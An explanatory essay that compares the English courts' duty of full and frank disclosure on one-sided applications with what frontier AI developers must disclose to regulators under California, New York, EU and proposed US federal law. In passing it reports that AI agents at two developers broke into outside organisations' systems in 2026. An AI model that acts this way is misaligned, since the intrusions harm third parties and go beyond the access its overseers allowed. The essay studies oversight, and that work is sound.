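# Ex parte orders, the duty of candour, and AI developers' safety submissions

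## One-sided decisions in courts and in AI regulation

A decision-maker who hears only one party cannot see what that party left out. Courts face this problem when a judge decides a request for an order after hearing only the party making it. Lawyers call such a request an *ex parte* application, from the Latin for "from one side", or a "without notice" application, because the applicant has not told the other side that it is going to court. Regulators of artificial intelligence have a similar problem, because much of what they know about a powerful new model comes from the company that built it, which has a large stake in their decisions.

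### When a court will hear one side

A judge ordinarily hears both sides before making an order. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from Jamaica and some other Commonwealth countries, set out the narrow exceptions in *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd* (2009). A Jamaican bank had decided to drop a corporate customer after allegations that the company was running a Ponzi scheme. By late November 2007 the company knew that its accounts would close on 14 January 2008. Three days before the closure, it went to court without notifying the bank and obtained an injunction, an order forbidding the bank to close the accounts. A judge who heard both sides in March found that the company had no case worth trying and refused the injunction. Jamaica's Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, and the Privy Council restored it.

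The Privy Council saw no reason why the bank should not have had notice. It held that a judge should not entertain an application without notice unless notice would let the other side defeat the order or there has been "literally no time" to give it. A person seeking a freezing order may apply without notice, because someone who learns that a court is about to freeze his assets can move them first. The judges said that "any notice is better than none" and thought a true lack of time would be rare, because an applicant who cannot give the full period of notice can usually give a shorter one or telephone.

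American federal courts apply similar conditions. Under Rule 65(b), in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, a judge may issue a temporary restraining order without notice only if sworn facts clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the court can hear the other side. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and the reasons the court should not require it. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period.

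Courts tolerate one-sided hearings because two safeguards help to make up for the missing side. The absent party is anyone whose interests the decision affects and whom the decision-maker has not heard. First, the applicant must tell the judge the material facts against its own case. In the English High Court's *Tugushev v Orlov and others* (2019), Mrs Justice Carr called this duty the "necessary corollary" of departing from the rule that judges hear both sides. Second, the absent party can contest the order at a return hearing soon afterwards. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, that hearing takes priority over most other matters, and the judge must dissolve the order if the party that obtained it does not proceed. The absent party can also ask the judge to dissolve the order before the hearing, on two days' notice.

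### Who looks for the evidence

How much a missing party matters depends on who gathers the evidence. In adversarial procedure, the parties do. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1991 that an adversarial judge does not investigate, and decides on "facts and arguments pro and con adduced by the parties" (quoted in Sklansky, 2009, *Harvard Law Review*). In inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker investigates.

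Social security hearings in the United States are a good example of inquisitorial procedure. In the US Supreme Court's *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), a woman who had failed to obtain disability benefits took three arguments to court. An appeals court declined to consider two of them, because she had not included them in her earlier request to the agency's own appeals council. The Supreme Court reversed. Four of the nine justices reasoned that the agency's hearing judge has a duty to investigate the facts and to develop the arguments both for and against granting benefits, and that the council's review is similarly broad. On that view it made little sense to penalise a claimant for missing points that officials had the main responsibility for finding. (A fifth justice reached the same result on the narrower ground that the agency had never warned claimants of any such penalty.)

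A one-sided application is awkward because a judge in an adversarial procedure relies on the parties for evidence, and only one party is present. An official in the position of the social security judge would look for the missing evidence.

AI regulators rely partly on what developers volunteer and partly on their own inquiries. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report about the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of the most powerful models. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as an inquisitorial body should. However, the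 developers' own employees answer these requests, and officials can ask specific questions only about things they have some reason to suspect.

### What a developer submits

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) follows the British government in defining frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A model can therefore lose its frontier status as more capable systems appear. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. The dangers discussed in the paper include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and systems that act independently enough to become hard to control.

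In a safety case, a company argues step by step, citing evidence for each step, that the risks of using its system for a particular purpose are acceptably low. The idea comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies traditionally showed that a product was safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to think through everything that might go wrong. With a safety case, the company has to make the argument itself, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. In several of these industries, a company cannot get a licence to build or operate a facility until the regulator has approved its safety case.

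A miniature example, on the pattern that Buhl and colleagues sketch for a frontier model, might run like this:

- Claim: Model M, which anyone can use through a free online account, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- Sub-claim 1: To cause such an event, M would have to be able either to guide a novice through making a biological weapon or to shut down a power grid unaided.
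- Sub-claim 2: M can do neither, and still could not after a year of expected improvements in the tools that people use with it.
- Evidence: the findings of the expert panel that settled on those two abilities, M's test results for both, and a report from outside testers who tried to draw them out.

Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe enough because it could not do the damage even if it tried. The risk threshold comes from their sketch, and the two abilities are only illustrations. A careful reader can check much of the argument from the page, including whether M could cause a thousand deaths in other ways and whether the test results support the second sub-claim. But the reader cannot tell whether the developer left out another test on which M did alarmingly well, because the argument would look the same either way.

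In the usual process, the developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes a single regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The reviewer may be very critical, but nobody in this process is assigned to argue that the system is unsafe. How well the process works is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, that there is little empirical evidence on the question, and that critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

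Developers also give regulators a lot of material other than safety cases, such as raw test results, incident reports and answers to official questions. A safety submission is anything a developer gives a regulator about a model's risks.

### Three arrangements

A regulator deciding whether to restrict a frontier model can end up hearing one side in three different ways.

In arrangement A, a developer submits evidence that its model is safe enough to avoid a restriction or get out of one. The absent party is the public, whom the model might harm. The EU has a routine version of this. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI), a set of commitments under the AI Act. A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks (roughly,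 its risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case. The United States provides an example of a government loosening a restriction. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June 2026 that the Commerce Department had lifted its limits on two Anthropic models after it reviewed the national security concerns and Anthropic worked with the government.

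The regulator partly represents the public in A. It has a public duty that a judge in a private dispute does not have, and it can employ experts. But it must also decide whether the submission is good enough, and an official who has to keep an open mind about a document will find it hard to attack it as forcefully as an advocate would.

In arrangement B, the developer's submission supports restricting its own model. The absent parties are the model's users, who could lose access, and rival developers, whom the regulator may later hold to the same standard. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a developer that cannot find its model's risks acceptable must take steps to make them acceptable before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must keep the model off the market, limit its release, withdraw it or recall it. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable by applying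 its own criteria to its own assessment.

Something close to B may soon happen on a larger scale. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies over the summer's break-ins. Proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Both developers had disclosed the break-ins themselves. The situation resembles B only loosely, since neither company asked for a restriction and a fine is not a restriction, but the developers would have supplied much of the evidence against them.

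B will often need no safeguard, because a company that speaks against its own product has little obvious reason to exaggerate. But a developer might welcome a restriction that it can afford and a smaller rival cannot, or might use a safety warning as a respectable reason for a limited release that suited it anyway. It would then have reason to leave out signs that the danger is slight or that a cheaper safeguard would do, whereas the developer in A, which wants to release its model, has reason to leave out signs of danger. The effect on rivals is plausible because signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* must all carry out "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, so what one developer tells the AI Office it can do may become what the Office expects of the others.

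In arrangement C, the government restricts a model on evidence from sources other than the developer, and the developer is the absent party. The American restrictions of 12 to 30 June began this way, with a letter that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), gave no specific details of the government's concern.

Only C has the form of a classic *ex parte* order. The government restrains a particular party without hearing it first, and that party has every reason to object once the order arrives. In A, the applicant wants freedom for itself, and if the regulator agrees, nobody receives an order. Someone whom the model might harm in two years' time has nothing to contest and may have no way of knowing that the regulator decided anything. B does impose a restriction, but the party best placed to fight it has already accepted it. In court,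 the return hearing does much to protect absent parties, but in A and B there is no obvious person to attend one, so their protection depends mostly on the developer's candour.

For that reason, A and B are the main subject, with C as a comparison. An independent evaluator reports what it finds but, unlike an opposing party, has no duty to argue against the developer, so the presence of outside evaluators does not settle the matter by itself. When a regulator hears only the developer before deciding whether to restrict a frontier model, is it enough that the developer must disclose the facts against its own case, or must the state also appoint someone to oppose it?

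## What a one-sided applicant must tell the court

English judges have spent more than 150 years working out how much a one-sided applicant must reveal about the weaknesses of its own case, mostly after an applicant was found to have revealed too little.

The best-known case is the Court of Appeal's *Rex v. Kensington Income Tax Commissioners* (1917). Princess Edmond de Polignac, who lived in Paris, wanted to stop the Kensington tax commissioners from taxing her foreign income. She would owe the tax only if she had been resident in Britain, and the commissioners thought she had been, at a house in the King's Road, Chelsea. She asked for an order calling on them to justify the tax, and the judges at first heard only her side. In an affidavit (a sworn written statement), she said that the house belonged to her brother and that she had stayed there as his guest. She did not mention that she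 had paid for the house, the furniture and the servants, or that she received the rent when the house was let. Her letters showed that she had looked for a way to have a London house without owing British income tax.

The court discharged (cancelled) the order without deciding whether the princess owed anything. Lord Justice Warrington held that a one-sided applicant must make "the fullest possible disclosure of all material facts within his knowledge", and loses any advantage gained by disclosing less. According to Lord Justice Scrutton, a clerk whom the princess's solicitors had dismissed gave copies of her letters to the tax commissioners, who put the information before the court. Scrutton remarked that she and her lawyers overflowed with candour only after that. Her breach of the duty of full disclosure gave the judges a reason to cancel the order, but they learned of the breach through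 an aggrieved clerk and an opponent who could use what he brought.

### What the duty covers

The modern starting point is a list of thirteen principles that Mrs Justice Carr (2019) drew from earlier cases in *Tugushev v Orlov*. Lord Justice Popplewell (2025) repeated the list in full as the current law in *Astor Asset Management 3 Limited & Ors v Ricardo Benjamin Salinas Pliego*.

An applicant must disclose every material fact. In *Apollo XI Limited v Nexedge Markets Limited*, Mr Justice Saini (2025) explained that a fact is material if a judge would wish to weigh it, whether or not it would have changed the result. The court decides what was material, so an applicant cannot excuse an omission by saying that it thought the fact unimportant. The Kensington judges relied on an 1850 case in which one judge compared the duty to that of someone buying insurance. A customer who conceals something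 that might affect the premium loses the cover, even if he did not know it mattered.

An unproven accusation can be a material fact. Popplewell cited a 1986 case in which a man obtained an injunction without mentioning that the police had recently arrested him and charged him with obtaining money by deception. The charge was relevant even though he might have been innocent, because every applicant for an injunction promises to pay for any harm the order wrongly causes, and the judge had to decide whether it was safe to accept his promise. The court discharged the injunction.

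However, judges do not expect an applicant to disclose everything in its files. Alexander Tugushev, who obtained a worldwide freezing order against a former business associate, had once received a six-year sentence for fraud in Russia. He told the first judge about the charge, the $3.7 million involved, the abuse of public office and the sentence, and said the case against him was false and political. He did not mention a police sting that had recorded incriminating conversations. Carr thought it would have been better for Tugushev to say more, but held that he had said enough, because any judge would assume that a six-year sentence rested on substantial evidence.

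The applicant must also disclose what it would have known if it had made proper inquiries. In *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that the amount of inquiry required depends on the nature of the case, the likely effect of the order on the other side, and the time the applicant actually had. The case followed the theft of gold bullion worth about £25 million at Heathrow Airport in 1983. The victims were tracing the proceeds through a series of property deals. Some police witness statements came to light after the victims had obtained an injunction, and the court did not treat them as having known the contents when they applied. Urgency can excuse untidy evidence but, according to Carr's list, it never excuses a failure to identify the legal claim and the main facts behind it.

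The applicant must then put the absent party's side by drawing attention to the evidence and arguments it can reasonably expect that party to raise, though not to every conceivable point. Saini wrote that one might say "counsel has to argue both sides" as a condition of being heard alone.

In 1917 Scrutton confined the duty to facts, reasoning that the court is supposed to know the law. Modern judges have extended the duty to points of law. Elliott (2020), in *Full and frank disclosure means more than just putting relevant matters in evidence*, describes how the political party UKIP obtained an order against publishing information from its members' email accounts. UKIP relied on the ordinary test for an injunction and did not mention the stricter one that the Human Rights Act sets for orders restraining publication. The judge called this a "serious breach of duty". In *Sinclair Pharmaceuticals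 v Burrell* (2025), the applicant left out weaknesses in its legal position, including a dispute over ownership. *Full and frank disclosure*, a review of three 2025 decisions by the law firm Farrer & Co, reports that the injunction failed because of this omission.

The applicant's presentation must be fair as a whole. The leading modern authority is *Fundo Soberano de Angola v dos Santos* (2018), which the litigation lawyers Browne, Price and Schurr summarise. Angola's sovereign wealth fund accused its former chairman and an investment manager of misappropriating its money, and obtained an order freezing up to $3 billion of assets. Popplewell, then a High Court judge, found eight breaches of the duty and discharged the order. He called fair presentation the "ultimate touchstone". In a complex case with many documents, an applicant fails this test if an unfair summary obscures the importance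 of a point, even if the point appears somewhere in the papers.

*Galagaev v Ananyev*, decided the same year, was a closer case. Investors in a Russian bank told the judge that a defendant's sale of its holdings in another bank showed a risk that it would put assets out of reach. They directed the judge to a translated news article indicating that Russia's central bank had required the sale, but they did not make this innocent explanation clear enough, and Mr Justice Males discharged the order. UKIP made the same mistake with an internal report in which two of the defendants denied knowing about a blackmail email. The report was in the evidence, but UKIP did not refer to it. "Nor is the duty discharged by putting a document in a bundle", the judge wrote.

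The duty continues until the other side is heard. If the applicant discovers it told the judge something wrong, or if circumstances change in a way that matters, it must go back and tell the judge. Waiting for the opponent to expose the mistake is risky. Princess de Polignac set out the true position in a second affidavit after the tax authorities had produced their evidence, and the Lord Chief Justice was "not impressed" by such a late disclosure.

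In *Fundo Soberano*, Popplewell held that lawyers have their own responsibility to make sure the client understands the duty and to supervise how the client carries it out. A summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, quotes him as calling this responsibility "a heavy one". Saini added that lawyers must check that the evidence supports the client's factual claims, rather than accept the client's account of it. He said the lawyers' involvement is one reason courts feel able to make one-sided orders, and noted that courts rarely make one for a person without a lawyer.

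This check is limited because, as Popplewell recognised, often only the client knows everything that is material. According to Capital Markets in Africa, he did not find that the Angolan fund's lawyers had deliberately broken the rules, but he thought it "less clear" whether the fund's staff had.

### What happens to an applicant who falls short

A court usually penalises non-disclosure by discharging the order immediately. According to Carr's list, it will do so even if the first judge would still have granted the order knowing everything. She called this a "penal approach", intended to deter later applicants. If only decisive omissions counted, an applicant with a strong case could leave out whatever it liked, and one with a doubtful case could gamble that the omission would look harmless afterwards.

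But the court has discretion to keep the order or make a new one. In *Brink's Mat*, the robbery victims had not told the first judge that one defendant, Stephen Kay, had apparently been frank with their loss adjusters about his relationship with a solicitor who had invested stolen money. His apparent frankness was material because it was some evidence that he had not known where the money came from. But the victims had left it out innocently and had a good arguable case, so Slade and colleagues kept the injunction. Slade thought ending it would be a punishment "out of all proportion to the offence", and Balcombe warned against letting the rule itself become an instrument of injustice.

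A judge can also choose an outcome between these. In *Galagaev* the investors lost their order but could apply again with a properly argued case. UKIP had to bear the costs of its original application, but the judge had already refused to continue the order, so setting it aside as well would have had no practical effect. In *Phlo Technologies v Tallaght Financial* (2025), a digital pharmacy had obtained an injunction to stop a lender from putting it into administration, a form of insolvency, but had not disclosed certain financial arrangements. Farrer & Co report that the judge kept the injunction because administration might have done irreparable harm, but made the pharmacy pay costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the party receiving them.

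An applicant that loses its order can still pursue its underlying claim. English courts are reluctant to end a claim even over serious misconduct. Later in the *Astor* litigation, the Court of Appeal found that the claimants had abused the court's process through a covert operation that tricked a solicitor into revealing his client's strategy. It still declined to strike out the fraud claim, according to Solicitors Journal's *Salinas Pliego v Astor Asset Management*.

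Farrer & Co think that the courts are getting tougher. *2025 in Review* (2025), by another law firm, Kingsley Napley, reports a second freezing order that the High Court discharged that year for lack of candour, in a case brought by J&J Snack Foods. These decisions show that judges punish the failures they discover, but not how often applicants comply, because successful concealment never reaches the law reports.

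The courts also limit complaints about non-disclosure, because a defendant with a weak case has a strong incentive to search the application for omissions. Slade suspected that some litigants were clutching at the rule like a plank in a shipwreck. In *Astor*, the Mexican businessman Ricardo Salinas had obtained freezing orders in a dispute over shares he had put up as security for a loan. The defendants listed thirteen matters they said cast doubt on his wealth and honesty, including a fine of about $34,000. Popplewell refused to deal with the trivial ones individually. He found no real reason to doubt that Salinas could pay the $114 million at issue, since Forbes had estimated his family's fortune at $9.9 billion.

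A judge will not normally try disputed facts when deciding the application, so a complaint usually fails at this stage if the defendant can prove the omission only by first winning a factual dispute that belongs at the trial. The sanction is therefore a stronger deterrent against omissions that a document can prove quickly than against those that depend on disputed facts.

### The undertaking, the time limit and the return hearing

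Besides making full disclosure, the applicant must normally give an undertaking in damages to obtain the order. This is a promise to the court to compensate the other side if the order causes loss and the court decides that the applicant should pay. Even an applicant who told the judge everything may have to pay if the order turns out to be wrong.

A promise from an applicant with no money is worth little, so the judge can require fortification, which is security for the promise, such as a bank guarantee or a payment into court. In *Astor*, Popplewell explained that the judge at the first hearing should estimate the loss the order might realistically cause before the absent party has a fair chance to bring its own evidence, usually a matter of weeks, and should resolve doubts in that party's favour. An applicant that gives too little evidence of its means should normally have to provide security.

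The judge limits the first order to a short period and sets a date for a return hearing. At that hearing, the applicant must justify the order again, and the other side can bring evidence and object to anything the applicant left out the first time.

In practice, relief can come slowly. The Angolan fund obtained its freezing order in April 2018, and the return hearing took place in late July. In *Hamza Lakhany v Danyaal Hasan*, a judge made a worldwide freezing order in the defendant's absence on 2 July 2025, and Judge Walden-Smith (2025) discharged it on 28 November, almost five months later.

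### One freezing order from application to discharge

The Apollo case shows what each safeguard can catch. In August 2024 Apollo XI, an investment company registered in the British Virgin Islands, lent $10 million to Nexedge, a London broker with a dozen employees. The loan was unsecured and had a ten-year term. Nexedge was to use it partly to seek wider permissions from its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

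By April 2025 the two sides had fallen out. Duncan Ting, a businessman who spoke for Apollo, told Nexedge's owner that he wanted the money back and intended to close Nexedge. On 10 April Nexedge suspended Ting's access to its office. The next day a laptop in the office recorded Marcelo Spina, Nexedge's incoming chief executive, for more than four hours without his knowledge while he worked and made phone calls.

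Apollo applied for a freezing order on 16 April without notifying Nexedge. It had to show that it had a good arguable claim, that there was a real risk that Nexedge would put its assets out of reach, and that an order would be just. Yuan Chen Liao, a director of Apollo, swore that Spina had "expressly admitted" on the recording that Nexedge meant to move funds offshore, with the aim of liquidating the company by 1 May. Under the heading "FULL DISCLOSURE", his affidavit mentioned, for example, that Nexedge had just paid some interest and that Apollo owned 49% of a company to which Nexedge had passed some of the loan, but it did not mention Ting's threat to close the business.

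The judge, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, asked how Apollo came to have the recording. Apollo's barrister told her he understood that some people had left a video call running when they went out of the office. Neither he nor the judge had listened to the recording. She concluded that Apollo had given full and frank disclosure, and made the order.

At this hearing the duty produced only a few modest admissions, which may even have made the application look more candid than it was. The judge asked a good question, but only Apollo was there to answer it. Her other precautions depended less on Apollo's honesty: she limited the order to 14 days, took an undertaking in damages and restricted reporting of the recording.

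The return hearing was due on 24 April, but the parties agreed to a series of extensions and it took place on 9 June. Meanwhile the order required Nexedge to get Apollo's consent for every item of spending. The FCA told Nexedge that it could not take the application for wider permissions further until it had considered the effect of the order and the lawsuit.

Saini heard both sides. Their barristers took him through the important parts of the transcript in only about half an hour, and he found no admission of the kind Liao had described. Apollo had been most worried by Spina's talk of a "move over", possibly by 1 May, but Spina was discussing a move to a new office a few yards away in Canary Wharf, which Ting had visited. Spina had also talked about pressing on with the FCA application, which a company about to flee the country would have little use for.

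Other parts of Apollo's evidence also proved unreliable. Liao had sworn that Apollo could not see into Nexedge's bank accounts, but it had live access to accounting records that drew on them every day. Apollo's barrister had told the first judge that Nexedge was partway through a seven-day period to remedy its alleged breaches, but Apollo had told Nexedge in its notice that the breaches could not be remedied, without explaining what they were. Apollo had now given three different accounts of how the recording came about. Saini thought Nexedge had a strong case that Ting had arranged for someone to bug the office, but left that question for trial.

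Saini discharged the order on 17 June because Apollo had presented its application unfairly. He did not need to settle the dispute about the loan to do so. Any one of three separate groups of failings would have been enough. He also found that Apollo had no good arguable case and that there was no real risk of Nexedge hiding its assets, so the order would have ended at the return hearing even if Apollo had been candid. Apollo had to pay indemnity costs.

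The harm already done remained. Saini thought the undertaking in damages offered no protection, because Apollo's only evidence of its means was a month-old screenshot of its bank balance. Nexedge had forecast that the wider permissions would help raise its yearly profit from £74,800 to £2.63 million. It withdrew its FCA application in November 2025 after, by its own account, the regulator indicated that the application would not succeed in the circumstances.

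Nexedge then tried to enforce the undertaking. In *Apollo XI Limited v Nexedge Markets Limited*, Nigel Cooper (2026), sitting as a deputy judge, noted that a wrongly restrained party can expect an inquiry into its losses "virtually as of right". He ordered one, as Solicitors Journal's *Apollo XI v Nexedge Markets* reports. Sixteen months after the freezing order, Nexedge could try to prove that the order had caused its losses and how large they were.

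Nexedge, which knew first-hand about the quarrel, the office move and the shared accounts, supplied almost everything that undid the order. A conscientious lawyer for Apollo could have found some of it by listening to the recording. But a judge who heard only Apollo could not have found most of it, however sceptical she was.

### The American rules

The American federal rules use similar safeguards but put the duty of candour elsewhere. Rule 65(b) requires sworn facts, a lawyer's certificate about notice and a 14-day limit. The order must also state the date and hour it was made, describe the injury, and explain why the injury is irreparable and why the judge acted without notice. The absent party can therefore see at once what it has to answer.

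In the United States, Rule 65(c) requires every applicant except the federal government to provide security for the costs and damages of anyone wrongfully restrained, in an amount the judge considers proper. In England the applicant promises to cover such losses, and the judge may ask for security to back the promise.

Rule 65 does not require an applicant to reveal the facts against its own case, but professional ethics rules require its lawyer to do so. States base their binding ethics rules on the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. In an *ex parte* proceeding, Model Rule 3.3(d) requires a lawyer to tell the court all material facts the lawyer knows that will enable it to make an informed decision, whether or not they are adverse. The official comment explains that an advocate ordinarily has to present only one side because the opponent will present the other.

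Rule 3.3(d) is narrower than the English duty. It covers only facts that the lawyer knows, whereas an English applicant must also disclose what proper inquiry would have revealed. The rule also binds the lawyer and not the client, and it does not specify what should happen to an order that a lawyer obtained by breaking it.

In *Carroll v. President and Commissioners of Princess Anne* (1968), the US Supreme Court explained why hearing only one side may not be enough, even when the applicant is candid. A white supremacist group had held a rally in Princess Anne, Maryland, and announced another for the following evening. On the day of the planned second rally, local officials obtained a ten-day court order against further rallies. They did not try to notify the group, although its members were apparently still in town and officials served the order on some of them that evening.

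The Supreme Court set the order aside. It accepted that judges may sometimes make short restraining orders without notice, but not orders restricting free speech when nobody has shown that notifying the other side was impossible. It reasoned that the facts about a public demonstration are hard to establish and harder to evaluate, and that a judge who hears only one side lacks "the fundamental instrument for judicial judgment", a hearing in which both parties can take part. The justices also thought that both sides were needed to draft a suitable order, because the group could have proposed narrower restrictions that would have kept the peace and still allowed it to speak. Neither reason depended on any dishonesty by the officials.

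Even an applicant that discloses everything it knows might still have no particular reason to look for the mildest order that would serve its purpose, whereas the absent party has a strong reason to do so.

### Neighbouring duties

Lawyers use "candour" for several obligations, and the duty of full disclosure is easy to confuse with the duty not to lie. No litigant may deceive the court, but in a two-sided hearing a party can generally keep quiet about the weak points in its case and leave the opponent to raise them. A one-sided applicant must disclose those points itself, and it can break this duty without saying anything false, as the robbery victims did in *Brink's Mat*. The judge in the UKIP case said that the obligation "is not limited to not 'hoodwinking' the Judge", and Elliott concludes that applicants must point out whatever could undermine their own application.

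The one-sided applicant's duty also differs from ordinary disclosure between parties. In English civil litigation, each side must usually tell the other which relevant documents it has, including those that damage its own case, and let the other side inspect them. Popplewell compared the lawyer's role in a one-sided application to that in ordinary disclosure, since in both the lawyer has to make sure that the client understands the obligation and meets it. But in ordinary disclosure the documents go to an opponent, who has every incentive to find the damaging ones and explain to the judge why they matter. A one-sided applicant must find the damaging documents itself, show them to the judge and explain their importance.

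A public authority has a duty of candour in judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful. The authority is usually the defendant, and it must explain fully and fairly how it reached its decision, including facts that help the challenger. In *R v Lancashire County Council, ex parte Huddleston* (1986), Sir John Donaldson, then head of the civil side of the Court of Appeal, said that such cases should proceed with "all the cards face upwards on the table" and that the authority starts with most of the cards. The duty rests on that imbalance of information and on the authority's obligation to serve the public, who have an interest in the court reaching the right answer even if the authority loses. The challenger is normally in court throughout and can question the authority's account.

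## What AI developers must tell regulators

The English duty of full disclosure suggests five questions to ask of AI law: whether a developer must volunteer adverse facts about its model, whether it must look for them, whether it must present them fairly, whether it must correct its disclosures later, and what happens if it fails to do any of these. Each of the main AI laws covers some of the court duty, but none copies it.

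### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains its requirements to the staff of AI companies. The law covers any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires more of "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

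A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, the developer must also summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results.

The law makes a large developer disclose some facts that count against its own model. If the developer's framework commits it to testing whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the model does alarmingly well, the developer has to report that result. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely decides which results it will have to publish. It can withhold worrying results from an experiment the framework did not require.

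The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that ran an experiment with worrying results and then announced that its model posed no serious danger would probably break this rule, but one that announced nothing would not. An applicant for an ex parte order, by contrast, cannot stay silent about unfavourable evidence.

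A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to avoid the subject, because silence is the safest way to comply. The objection has some force where the law lets a developer say nothing, but a duty to disclose makes silence the risky choice.

SB 53 also leaves the search for adverse facts mostly to the developer. A large developer must follow its own framework, so it has to run the tests it promised, but the law does not prescribe any. The law also does not expressly require a developer to revise its published report on a model when later evidence contradicts the report. The closest thing to a running update is that every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal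 use of models.

The legislature softened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception, made the internal-use summaries confidential, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote applies only to large developers. For the smallest of these, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

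SB 53 may do more to expose omissions by protecting whistleblowers, who could do what the clerk did in the Kensington case. It forbids a developer to retaliate against California employees responsible for assessing or managing risk who tell the state's Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. All California employees are protected if they reasonably believe that they are reporting a breach of the law. But if the law did not require the company to publish an alarming result, an employee who knows about it may have no breach to report, and would then have to rely on the narrower protection for reports of danger.

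New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe the amended law as quite similar to California's, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, where California allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union

EU law comes closer to the duty of candour owed to a court, particularly in requiring developers to look for unfavourable facts. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

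Kodama and Chen report that, under the Code of Practice, a signatory's evaluators should have adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, which may include a version with most of its safeguards removed. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. A signatory must normally bring in independent external evaluators as well, unless the new model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. A developer that follows these rules will find problems it might never have looked for under its own framework alone.

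The developer must then send the Model Report to the AI Office. In it, the developer must state when its justification of the risks would no longer hold. This resembles an applicant's duty to put the absent party's side, because the developer has to identify weak points in its own argument. The report must also include any external evaluators' reports and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations. Random samples are a good safeguard against unfair presentation because the developer cannot choose only the reassuring ones.

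Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification. They must normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. This duty to correct lasts longer than the one owed to a court.

The Code has no general rule requiring signatories to disclose every material fact against their conclusions. It lists what a Model Report must contain, and a developer can complete the list without mentioning an unfavourable fact that falls outside it. The Code is also voluntary. Meta, for example, declined to sign and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies should expect more requests for information.

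Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This rule goes well beyond California's because it also covers incomplete answers.

But whether an answer is complete depends on the question. If the AI Office asks for every evaluation that bears on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the developer risks a fine by leaving one out. If the Office asks only for the evaluations mentioned in the Model Report, the developer can withhold any others. A lawyer may answer a request on a developer's behalf, but Article 91 keeps the developer fully responsible for the answer. Unlike the English courts, the Act does not give the lawyer a separate duty to check it.

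### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create federal rules for frontier developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, another House member wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still a proposal on 2 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The provisions discussed here come from the text dated 22 July. They could displace much of SB 53 and RAISE, because the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same areas.

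Section 4 resembles the California law. A developer would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering each assessment of catastrophic risk it conducted under its framework and its results. Under Section 4(e), the developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in this report or "convey a false impression" about any subject the report must cover.

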